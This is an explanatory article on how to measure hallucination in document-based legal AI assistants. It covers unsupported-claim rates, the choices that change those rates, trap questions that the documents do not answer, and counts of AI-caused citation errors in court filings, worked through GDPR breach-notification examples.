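# Measuring hallucination in document-based legal AI: unsupported-claim rates and questions the documents do not answer

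## How legal assistants answer from documents, and where invention enters

A document-based legal assistant is a program that answers questions about the law, or about a client's papers, by searching a set of documents and using a language model to write a reply from the results. The model has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes the answer by making that prediction repeatedly. Engineers call this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Legal publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell these assistants, and part of the appeal is that a lawyer can check the answer against the passages it came from. However, the answers sometimes contain statements the documents don't support. These are usually called hallucinations, but the term covers several different faults, which evaluators have to tell apart before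 they can count them.

### From question to answer

Suppose a law firm gives an AI assistant the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), some official guidance, and the firm's own old memos. A lawyer then asks how soon a company must report a data breach to the regulator.

Before the question arrives, the system has cut every document into chunks, short passages that the search returns whole. For example, the test collection in *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) has 4,876 chunks from a criminal-law handbook for judges in the Australian state of Victoria. Each chunk has at most 512 tokens, a token being a word or part of one.

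An embedding model then converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way. If q is the question's list and c a chunk's, the system typically scores the chunk by the cosine of the angle between them, q·c / (|q||c|), and keeps the few chunks with the highest scores. This helps when the question and the document use different words. Article 33 of the GDPR, which holds the answer, requires a "controller" to "notify" a "supervisory authority", whereas the lawyer typed "company", "report" and "regulator". A keyword search would have little more than "data breach" to match. Many systems run both kinds of search. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a further stage, reranking, in which a second model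 compares each candidate chunk with the question and passes on only the best.

Finally, the system gives the language model the question and the selected chunks, usually with an instruction to answer from those chunks. The model might write: "The company must notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Late notice must give reasons. Failure to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover."

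The chunk from Article 33 contains everything in that answer except the fine. The fine is in Article 83, which the search did not return. The model still gave the correct figure because it drew on model memory, meaning what it learned in training rather than what the system showed it. The system does not prevent this. The chunks and the instruction make some continuations more likely than others, but the same trained network produces every word, and the finished text does not show which words are based on a chunk.

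### Where the answer goes wrong

When the collection does not contain the answer to a question, the assistant should abstain, which means replying that it cannot answer from the available documents. Leung and colleagues describe a question about how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved chunks covered 2018 but contained nothing on fundraising, and their system replied that the company had raised no funds that month. A legal assistant would make the same mistake if it asserted that nobody gave notice of termination because the file contained no such notice.

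In other cases the collection holds the answer but the search fails to deliver it. Chunking alone can cause this. In one example, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the chunk with the reason referred only to "the country", so the search scored it as irrelevant. Reranking can cause it too. In another example, the question was which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. The system found both sentences but dropped the chunk about Price, who had received eight years, before the writing stage. It answered that Torres had, with four years, and added that the context did not mention Price's sentence.

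The model can also misreport a chunk that it received intact. Asked about the sentences of M. Ward and Q. Ruiz, the system correctly reported Ward's four years, but for Ruiz it stated that he or she could appeal within 30 days instead of giving the five-year sentence.

The remaining category is material that the model adds itself, as with the GDPR fine. Leung and colleagues divide it into plain fabrication and reliance on memory. Their system fabricated when it gave a hospital patient a history of Parkinson's disease that was not in the retrieved text. It relied on memory when it calculated a company's liabilities itself, although the documents did not contain enough information to give any answer.

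Leung and colleagues ran their system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and an automatic grader marked 832 of the answers as wrong. It traced about 30% of these to chunking, 32% to the search, 7% to reranking and 33% to the writing model. These percentages are rough, since the grader agreed with human annotators about the responsible stage only 57.8% of the time and attributed errors to the writing model more often than they did. Misreading was the main fault in 178 answers, fabrication in only 34 and reliance on memory in only 4. Leung and colleagues think reliance on memory was rare because the questions concerned details that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. But a model has probably seen many statutes and leading cases, so a legal assistant has far more memory to draw on.

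The low figure for fabrication also depends on how errors are classified. When the search misses a chunk and the model invents an answer, the grader can record a search error. *Legal RAG Bench* scores search and support separately. Butler and Butler put 100 questions to every pairing of three embedding models with two language models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writing the answers, the best embedding model found the right passage for 86% of questions, and the retrieved passages supported 97% of the answers. With Google's embedding model, the search found the right passage for only 53%, and support fell to 82%. The same change lowered support for the answers of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by only three points, from 95% to 92%. So models invent more when the search fails, some much more than others. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes the best-scoring embedding model, so its lead should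 be confirmed by someone else. Their conflict of interest is less of a concern for the comparison between the two language models, since they sell neither.

### Support and truth

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested eight legal RAG systems on the GDPR and a second legal collection. The weakest systems hallucinated in nearly half of their answers, but most of the hallucinations were isolated statements in otherwise supported text. Testers therefore often evaluate individual claims instead of whole answers. A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. The sample answer about the data breach contains at least four: the time limit, the exception for low-risk breaches, the duty to give reasons, and the fine.

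A passage can entail a claim, contradict it, or do neither. It entails the claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. For example, Article 33 entails that late notice must give reasons. It contradicts the claim if the two cannot both be true, as with Article 33 and "the company must report every breach, however trivial". It does neither if it doesn't settle whether the claim is true, as with Article 33 and claims about fines. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) notes that ContractNLI, a dataset for testing software on contracts, uses the same three categories. A claim is unsupported if no retrieved chunk entails it, whether or not any chunk contradicts it.

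Entailment is a strict standard, and the way legal texts are drafted makes it harder to meet. Article 33 requires notice without undue delay, so it does not entail "The company has 72 hours," even though that sounds like a fair summary. A company that could have reported after ten hours may already be late if it waits seventy.

A claim is faithful if the retrieved chunks entail it. Some faithful claims state the law correctly and others misstate it, and the same is true of unfaithful claims.

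| | True of the law | False of the law |
|---|---|---|
| **A retrieved chunk entails it** | Late notice must give reasons. | The company must report within 24 hours, where feasible. |
| **No retrieved chunk entails it** | Failure to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. | The company must tell every affected customer within the same 72 hours. |

The 24-hour limit could come from one of the firm's old memos. The European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR set that limit, but the final text replaced it. If the search returns a memo from that year, an assistant that repeats the limit is faithful to the memo but wrong about the law. No such source explains the claim about customers. The GDPR requires a company to tell the people affected only when the risk to them is high, and it sets no number of hours. A test of faithfulness would pass the false 24-hour claim and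 fail the true one about the fine.

### Errors that reached the courts

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. RAG directly addresses this problem because it retrieves real cases. It does less to prevent an assistant from citing a real case for something the court never held.

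The researcher Damien Charlotin records both faults in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes matters in which a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material and, as an exception, some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 1,455 matters in mid-May 2026. In October, Demir reported 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Robert (2026) gives the latest total, 2,334 on 23 November, in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. One matter can fall into several categories, and the entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresentation.

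Misrepresented cases are harder to catch than invented ones. A free lookup tool will show whether a case exists, but Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that only a careful reading will show whether it supports the point. Misrepresentations can remain even after a brief is challenged. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

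These totals are not error rates, because the database doesn't record how many filings people prepared with AI. It includes a case only if someone noticed the error, a court wrote about it, and Charlotin learned of the decision. Counts also differ between sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three counts of American cases from early June: Charlotin had 1,058, the research service Lexis 889 and its rival Westlaw 797.

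The trend is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, and doubts that there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the count would also fall if errors shifted from citations of invented cases, which a lookup exposes, to misdescriptions of real ones, which it doesn't.

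Legal scholars Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park looked for the rate of invalid citations in a dataset of millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. They report no spike in their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Roughly 6% of citations were defective across the whole period, including the years before generative AI. Human carelessness is thus common enough to hide many citations invented by AI, and the scholars found the two very hard to tell apart at scale.

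Court records cannot show how often a particular assistant invents information. Measuring that requires asking it a fixed set of questions and checking every answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) did this with commercial legal research tools and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses.

Researchers differ on what a hallucination test for legal assistants should score. Some would count the claims in an answer that no retrieved chunk supports. Others would pose trap questions, which look answerable but have no answer in the documents, and record whether the assistant abstains. A third group would check the answer against the law itself, because a retrieved chunk can clearly support a claim that is still legally wrong.

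## The first view: count the claims that no retrieved passage supports

Counting unsupported claims resembles how lawyers already review answers. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they do this. The lawyers typically split the answer into separate assertions, often in their heads, and checked each one against the contract or another source. They also considered whether each correct assertion was relevant and whether the answer omitted anything critical. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a lawyer who receives an AI answer mainly has to verify it, and does so by comparing each claim with its cited source. If the source doesn't support the claim, the lawyer has to restart the research.

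The method also saves work because it needs no reference answers, meaning answers that experts hold to be correct. Lawyers take a long time to write these and have to revise them when the law changes. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed their test for developers who have no such answers, and mention law as a field where information changes constantly. Evaluators need only the question, the retrieved chunks and the system's answer, so they can score answers to the questions that a firm's lawyers really ask.

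Finally, the method helps locate faults. It compares the answer with exactly what the system showed the language model, so an unsupported claim is something the model added or misread, even if a poor search made that more likely. Butler and Butler check for support first and look for search and reasoning errors only in answers that pass, because nobody can verify an unsupported answer on its own. In their view, whether a lawyer can verify a conclusion often matters at least as much as whether it is true, since "true but unverifiable conclusions can never be proven to be true". "Never" is too strong, because a lawyer can look up the GDPR fine in Article 83 even if the assistant never retrieved it. But the lawyer then has to find Article 83 without help, which is work the assistant was supposed to save.

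### How the method developed

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts, of which Wikipedia supported 58%. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so judging each sentence as a whole would have hidden much of the detail.

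The score rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia partly because they roughly meet these assumptions. Legal answers often don't meet them, because lawyers dispute what a provision implies and a wrong deadline usually does more harm than a wrong article number. A firm's documents may also conflict, as the GDPR and the old memo with the 24-hour limit do.

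Es and colleagues adapted the method to RAG later in 2023 by replacing Wikipedia with the retrieved chunks. They prompt a language model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements, then prompt it again to judge, yes or no, whether the chunks support each statement. The answer's faithfulness score is the share of statements judged supported, so the share of unsupported claims is one minus faithfulness.

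*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. It also writes each claim as a triplet, such as (late notice, must give, reasons), because free-form statements tend to overlap and are hard to define consistently. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which several of the same researchers built on RefChecker, brings back the reference answer to separate unsupported claims that are correct from those that are not. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) applies both tools to 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code.

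### Scoring one answer

Suppose someone has stolen an employee's laptop containing customer records, and a lawyer asks whether the company must tell the customers. The search returns three chunks of the GDPR:

- Chunk A, from Article 34, requires the company to tell people without undue delay if a breach is likely to put their rights at high risk. The notice must be in clear and plain language and include certain items listed in Article 33.
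- Chunk B, also from Article 34, contains the exemptions. One covers data that encryption has made unreadable. Another applies if telling people individually would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then make a public announcement or do something equally effective.
- Chunk C, from Article 33, lists those items, which include a contact point for further information.

The assistant writes under the heading "Notifying customers": "The company must tell the affected customers without undue delay if the theft is likely to put their rights at high risk. The notice must be in plain language and give a contact point. The company is exempt if encryption makes the records unreadable to the thief. If telling everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it need not inform customers at all. It must send any notice by registered post. Failure to notify can bring a fine of up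 to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The company therefore has to tell its customers about this theft."

The evaluator, or more often a language model, first splits the answer into claims. Most sentences here contain one claim, but the sentence about the notice's content contains two, one about plain language and one about the contact point.

Each claim then has to make sense on its own. "It must send any notice by registered post" becomes "The company must send any notice to affected customers by registered post." "Failure to notify" becomes "failure to notify affected customers", since the company also has a duty to notify the regulator. Each claim also has to keep its conditions. If the splitter shortened the opening sentence to "The company must tell the affected customers without undue delay", Article 34 would not entail the claim, and the assistant would lose a mark for something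 it didn't write.

Next, a judge model (a language model that decides whether a claim is supported) compares each claim with the chunks, which it must receive in full. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports figures from a second round of scoring because the first used shortened passages. The shortening affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from the RAG system and none of the 241 from the other system.

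The judge then labels each claim:

| | Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company must tell affected customers without undue delay if the theft is likely to put their rights at high risk. | Entailed | Chunk A |
| 2 | The notice must be in plain language. | Entailed | Chunk A |
| 3 | The notice must give a contact point. | Entailed | Chunks A and C together |
| 4 | The company need not tell customers if encryption makes the records unreadable to the thief. | Entailed | Chunk B |
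| 5 | If telling everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, the company need not inform customers at all. | Contradicted | Chunk B requires an announcement or equivalent |
| 6 | The company must send any notice by registered post. | Neutral | No chunk mentions post |
| 7 | Failure to notify affected customers can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. | Neutral | No chunk mentions fines |
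| 8 | The company has to tell its customers about this theft. | Neutral | Nothing shows how high the risk is or whether the laptop was encrypted |

Finally, the evaluator counts the unsupported claims and finds four out of eight, a rate of 50%. Claims 6 and 7 get the same label, even though the fine is real and the registered post is invented.

### Choices that change the number

The 50% depends on several rules that evaluators set differently.

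| Rule | Unsupported claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| One chunk must support the claim alone | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| The closing inference does not count as a claim | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| The fine counts as two claims, one for each limit | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Only contradictions count | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |

Claim 3 is supported only if chunks may be combined, because Chunk A does not mention a contact point and Chunk C concerns the report to the regulator. The claim would fail under a literal reading of a rule that some retrieved chunk must entail it. Evaluators sometimes check one document at a time because the judge model cannot process all of them together, as in the version of Ragas in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025). The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) allows reasonable synthesis across several statements. Combining chunks seems right for law because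 statutes rely heavily on cross-references, but the judge model could join part of an old memo to part of the current regulation and approve a rule that appears in neither.

The choice between counting all unsupported claims and counting only contradictions makes the largest difference. A contradiction is a clearer error because a document given to the model showed that the claim was wrong. But the documents often neither support nor contradict an invented duty. For example, no provision of the GDPR states that companies may use something other than registered post, so counting only contradictions would miss claim 6.

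Some claims are only partly supported, such as "The notice must be in plain language and go by registered post." *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* gives these a separate label. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if the evidence justifies its full meaning. Min and colleagues consider partial support too subjective, so they avoid the category by splitting claims into smaller ones. But this splitting also changes the unsupported-claim rate, as the example of the fine shows.

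Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a claim. A heading such as "Notifying customers" makes no claim, so it can be left out. Hedges are harder to decide. *RankJudge* and *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* both prompt the model to skip them, which is sensible for "this is only general information". But if the assistant had written that the company "probably" has to tell its customers, dropping "probably" would make the claim stronger than it was in the answer. The closing inference should count, in a legal test at least, because it answers the lawyer's question and the client may act on it.

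Claims that something is absent cause a different problem. Qian and colleagues show an audit of an answer about a marketing contract. The assistant said the agreement did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause on revenue sharing, and the judge marked the claim as unsupported. The claim may well be true, but no single clause could show it. *RankJudge* has the judge skip claims of absence unless the documents directly contradict them. This avoids marking down an assistant for correctly reporting a gap, but it can also let through an unfounded assurance that a contract contains no penalty clause.

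Evaluators can also restrict the comparison to the sources that the answer cites. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* automatically marks uncited claims as unsupported. The answer about the laptop cites nothing, so its rate would be 100% under that rule. The rule is better for testing whether a lawyer can follow the citations than for measuring how much the model invented.

### From claims to answers

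Suppose an evaluator scores N answers. Answer i contains nᵢ claims, of which uᵢ are unsupported and kᵢ are contradicted. Σ means a sum over all answers.

- Unsupported-claim rate = Σuᵢ / Σnᵢ
- Answer-level rate = (number of answers with uᵢ ≥ 1) / N
- Strict claim-level rate = Σkᵢ / Σnᵢ
- Strict answer-level rate = (number of answers with kᵢ ≥ 1) / N

The claim-level formulas pool the claims from all answers. Hu and colleagues calculate a rate for each answer and average the rates. Applied to unsupported claims, their method gives (1/N) Σ(uᵢ/nᵢ), where N is the number of answers and answer i has uᵢ unsupported claims out of nᵢ. If one answer has 20 claims, another has two, and each contains one unsupported claim, the pooled rate is 2/22, or 9%, but the average of the two rates, 5% and 50%, is 27.5%. The results differ because pooling gives more weight to answers with more claims, while averaging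 weights all answers equally. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which method produced it.

Every contradicted claim is also unsupported, so a strict rate cannot exceed the corresponding broad rate if both come from the same set of labels. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* reports some strict rates that are higher than the broad ones. For one GPT-4 system on the civil code, the strict answer-level rate is 20.8% and the broad rate is 15.5%. These two figures cannot come from the same labels, so subtracting one from the other is not valid.

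The answer-level rate is usually much higher than the claim-level rate, because an answer has many chances to go wrong. Let p be the probability that any one claim is unsupported, and suppose that errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. A claim is then supported with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in an answer are supported with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one unsupported claim is therefore

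1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2% and n = 18, the answer-level rate is about 30%. With the same p and only five claims per answer, it is just under 10%. An assistant that writes longer answers will therefore have a higher answer-level rate even if its individual claims are equally reliable. To keep the answer-level rate at 5% with 18 claims per answer, p would have to be below 0.3%.

In practice, errors are concentrated in fewer answers than they would be if they were independent. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* reports results for a system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 and answered 149 questions on the GDPR, with an average of 17.9 claims per answer. The published counts add up to 51 hallucinated claims out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one, but only 30 answers, or 20%, did. Half of those 30 had more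 than one. Part of the gap arises because the answers varied greatly in length, but errors probably also cluster, since a model that misreads one provision may draw several false conclusions from it. The study reports a lower claim-level rate for this system, 1.5%, apparently because it averages over answers.

For a lawyer, the answer-level rate better reflects how often an answer needs correcting. The claim-level rate is better for comparing systems whose answers differ in length. Neither rate measures how serious the errors are, since both count a wrong deadline the same as a wrong date in a footnote.

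### Separating memory from invention

RAGChecker can tell the correct fine from the invented registered post, because it also compares each claim with a reference answer. It places every claim in one of three groups:

- Faithful: the retrieved chunks entail the claim.
- Self-knowledge: the chunks do not entail it, but the reference answer does. The model presumably got it from memory.
- Hallucination: neither the chunks nor the reference answer entail it.

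Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields, none of them law. When GPT-4 wrote answers from the results of a keyword search, 87.9% of its claims were faithful (supported by a retrieved passage), 3.4% were self-knowledge (unsupported but correct) and 8.7% were hallucinations (unsupported and incorrect). Its unsupported-claim rate was therefore 12.1%, and more than a quarter of those claims were correct.

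Suppose an expert's reference answer to the laptop question contains claims 1 to 4 and the fine, and explains that the duty to tell customers depends on the risk and on encryption. The assistant's answer is then 50% faithful, 12.5% self-knowledge and 37.5% hallucination. If the expert had left out the fine, that claim would count as a hallucination and the split would be 50%, 0% and 50%, even though the assistant's answer was the same. The second comparison therefore loses the method's main practical advantage, and its result depends on how complete the reference answer is.

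The word "hallucination" can also mislead readers, because it covers less here than in many other tests. The claim-level rates in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* appear to exclude correct claims that a system makes from memory, since they are identical to the RAGChecker hallucination scores that Das and colleagues report for the same systems. Yet the paper defines a hallucinated claim as one that is neutral or contradicted, which sounds like any unsupported claim.

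People also disagree about whether such claims are a fault. Ru and colleagues prefer a low self-knowledge score when a system is supposed to rely only on its documents. LatticeFlow, a company that sells evaluation software, says in *RAG Hallucination* that drawing on training data may be acceptable but fabrication is not. The stricter position is more persuasive for a lawyer who must cite a source, while the separate hallucination score is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often the model makes things up.

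### What the count leaves out

The unsupported-claim rate covers only the claims an answer contains. Hu and colleagues do not consider source material that the answer leaves out, though they accept that it may matter for some tasks. Such omissions often matter in law. If the assistant had given only claim 1, its unsupported-claim rate would have been zero, but the lawyer would not have learned about the encryption exemption, which could decide the case.

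Enguehard and colleagues add a label for missing information. In one of their examples, an assistant described the payment terms of a service contract but left out that the supplier could suspend its services if the customer paid late. Both relevant points it made were correct, so its correctness score was 100%. Its recall, correct points divided by correct plus missing points, was two out of three. But finding omissions requires either a reference answer or a judge who can read the whole document and decide what a complete answer would contain.

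An assistant can also get a low rate by saying very little. For example, the statement "The GDPR contains rules on telling people about breaches" is fully supported but almost useless. Min and colleagues found that Alpaca and Vicuna models of the same size had very similar scores, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 facts and Alpaca's about 17. They recommend publishing the average number of facts alongside the score.

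An answer that makes no claims has no unsupported-claim rate, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Min and colleagues remove such responses before scoring. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined fewer than 1%. Min and colleagues think declining probably improved ChatGPT's score, so they also recommend reporting how often a model declines. An evaluator still cannot tell from that figure whether the model declined the right questions.

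## The second view: ask what the documents do not answer

Evaluators can test whether an assistant declines the right questions by asking trap questions, which they know the documents do not answer. They therefore also know the right reply, which is usually to abstain.

Most tests cannot show this, because every question in them has an answer. Demir notes that almost all legal datasets put the correct answer among the candidates, whereas a lawyer checking a citation has no such guarantee. Tests of finished products can have the same gap. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that answers questions about official notices and similar documents and is designed to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. It scored 97.7 on 200 questions, against 88.1 for a hosted search service. But every question had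 a source document, so neither score measures how the systems respond when there is none.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argue in *Know What You Don't Know* that when the documents answer every question, a model can pick the text that seems closest to the question without checking that it contains the answer. Such a test can reward this habit, which leads the model to make up an answer when the documents don't contain one.

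People also often ask unanswerable questions without meaning to. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that the policies did not answer. Of those that were relevant and clearly worded, the experts thought 95.7% were questions a policy could reasonably be expected to answer. A lawyer can likewise ask a question that a client's contract does not answer, since nobody knows what a document leaves out before reading it.

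### From reading tests to RAG

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD 2.0, a test in which a model reads a paragraph and answers questions about it. They added 53,775 unanswerable questions, written by crowdworkers, to an existing set. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentioned an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question was what the 1937 treaty was called, and the plausible wrong answer was the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

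The best model scored 66.3 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, while humans scored 89.5. On the older test, where every question had an answer, the same kind of model had scored 85.8. About half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions were the plausible ones meant as bait. Software also produced unanswerable questions by swapping words or pairing questions with other paragraphs. These were much easier, and the best scores on those tests were at least 15 points higher.

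SQuAD 2.0 gave the model one paragraph. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to RAG and called it "negative rejection". Their RGB benchmark gave models five web passages that were related to the question but did not contain the answer, and told them to reply with a set sentence if the information was insufficient. The best model, ChatGPT, declined only 45% of the English questions. Another model, asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, answered with Germany's total from a passage about the 2018 games. Today's models are far stronger, but a legal assistant can make the same kind of mistake by answering from last year's version of a regulation.

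In RGB, the refusal rate also depended heavily on how Chen and colleagues identified refusals. When they counted only the exact refusal sentence, ChatGPT's rate was 24.67% in English and 5.33% in Chinese. The rates rose to 45% and 43.33% when a language model judged whether the reply amounted to a refusal.

The passages in RGB came from web searches, so the benchmark could not test an assistant on a firm's own collection. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, offered a way to do that. Their framework, UAEval4RAG, generates unanswerable requests for any set of documents. It covers six kinds, shown here with legal examples:

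| Kind of request | Legal example | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "How long do we have to respond?" | Decline, ask for details, or cover several possibilities |
| False presupposition | "When is the annual breach summary due under the GDPR?" | Decline or correct the assumption |
| Nonsensical | "How many hours does a breach weigh?" | Decline, ask what the user means, or point out the problem |
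| Modality-limited | "Play me the recording of the hearing." | Explain that the system cannot handle the format |
| Safety-concerned | "How can we hide this breach from the regulator?" | Decline or explain the harm |
| Out-of-database | "What did the regulator decide in the Harbour Hotels case?" | Decline or point out that the documents lack the information |

For the first five kinds, the software picks a random passage and has a language model write a request of the chosen kind and explain why it fits. A second prompt checks the result. For out-of-database requests, the software extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles on them, and has a model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the original collection and keeps the question only if the best-matching passages do not answer it. Three of the researchers reviewed samples of 100 requests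 and found that 92% fitted their definitions.

Peng and colleagues then varied the instruction that accompanies the retrieved passages. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the system replied acceptably to 49% of the unanswerable requests with the default prompt. When they told the model to look for unclear, mistaken, nonsensical or unsafe questions, this rose to 84.7%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 88.4% to 87.2%. They also tried a stricter prompt, telling the model to use only the supplied passages and otherwise refuse. On a harder set, where answers combine facts from several passages, this prompt cut the share of answerable questions the system answered from 79.6% to 25%.

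Evaluators therefore have to publish the prompt with the score, since the same model can look reckless or useless depending on its instructions. However, the jump to 84.7% is weaker evidence of how the model handles questions the documents do not answer. The successful prompt describes the kinds of request in the test almost one by one. In a similar set-up with the default prompt, GPT-4o already gave acceptable replies to 81% of out-of-database requests and 81% of those with a false presupposition, but only 17% of underspecified requests and 32% of modality-limited ones. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from kinds of request that have little to do with inventing law.

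### Ways to build a legal trap

The most direct method is to remove the governing provision from the collection, but other documents may repeat the answer. Deleting Article 33 of the GDPR would not be enough to make a question about the 72-hour limit for reporting a breach unanswerable, because recital 85 repeats the limit and the firm's memos probably do too. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, dealt with this problem in the criminal-law handbook that Butler and Butler use. For each of the 100 questions, they removed the supporting passage and everything else in the same group of sections, so removing section 5.7.3 also removed 5.7.11.

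They then gave four language models ten of the remaining passages. The models correctly abstained 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74% of the time when a keyword search had chosen the ones closest to the question. A trap should therefore leave the neighbouring provisions in place, because a real search would return them.

An evaluator can also leave the documents as they are and ask about a rule made after they were last updated. Suppose the firm last updated its documents in June and the regulator issued a breach-reporting code in September. The evaluator could ask when the supplementary report is due under the code. Lawyers often face this situation, because they hear about new rules before anyone adds them to the database. The rule must also be newer than the model's training data, or the model may already know it. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026)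 uses this method to build unanswerable questions from updates to the video game Minecraft.

A third method changes one fact so that the nearest provision no longer applies. Rajpurkar and colleagues found many such changes in SQuAD 2.0, including swapped names and dates, added negations, and conditions that nothing in the paragraph satisfied. In a legal test, the stolen laptop could hold only the records of deceased customers. A search for breach deadlines would still return Article 33 and its 72-hour deadline, but the GDPR does not apply to data about dead people and leaves the matter to national law, which this collection does not contain. The assistant has to notice that the word "deceased" takes the case outside the rule.

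The evaluator can also replace the right authority with a similar one. For example, a 2013 EU regulation gave telecoms providers 24 hours to report breaches. If that regulation replaces Article 33 and the question concerns a retailer, an assistant that answers "24 hours" has applied the wrong law, even though it can cite a real text. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) uses this method for Korean law. In 123 of the 279 questions of one type, the model receives a similar but wrong statute, and in another 107 it receives only some of the statutes it needs. These questions are multiple-choice and the missing statute is among the options, so they test whether a model detects that a statute is missing but not whether it would abstain. Demir's test of missing court holdings comes closer to testing abstention.

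### When the question assumes something false

A trap can also be a question about a duty that does not exist, such as "What is the deadline for filing the annual breach summary under the GDPR?" The GDPR requires companies to keep a record of breaches but not to file a yearly summary. In the other traps, the answer exists outside the documents, so the assistant should say that it cannot find it. In this one, the assistant should say that the duty does not exist, because a lawyer who is told only "I cannot answer that" may keep looking for the deadline.

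*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the question of why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when in fact she joined the majority. An answer that gives reasons for the dissent is invented, but the paper also marks down a reply that only declines to discuss the case without a citation, because it does not correct the mistake in the question.

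Whether an assistant can justify a correction depends on what it has retrieved. If a lawyer asks why the GDPR makes companies report even harmless breaches, the assistant can correct the assumption by citing Article 33, which exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The assumption about the annual summary is harder to correct because no provision explicitly rules it out, and five retrieved chunks cannot show that none of the GDPR's 99 articles requires one. Even the full text would not exclude a duty under national law.

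An assistant that replies "there is no such duty" may therefore be right without having grounds for it. The same reply about the regulator's September code would be wrong. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, meaning that the model asserts that what the question asks about does not exist when it has only failed to find it. Asked about the annual summary, a careful assistant would reply that the retrieved provisions do not require one, mention the duty to keep records, and leave open whether other law requires a summary.

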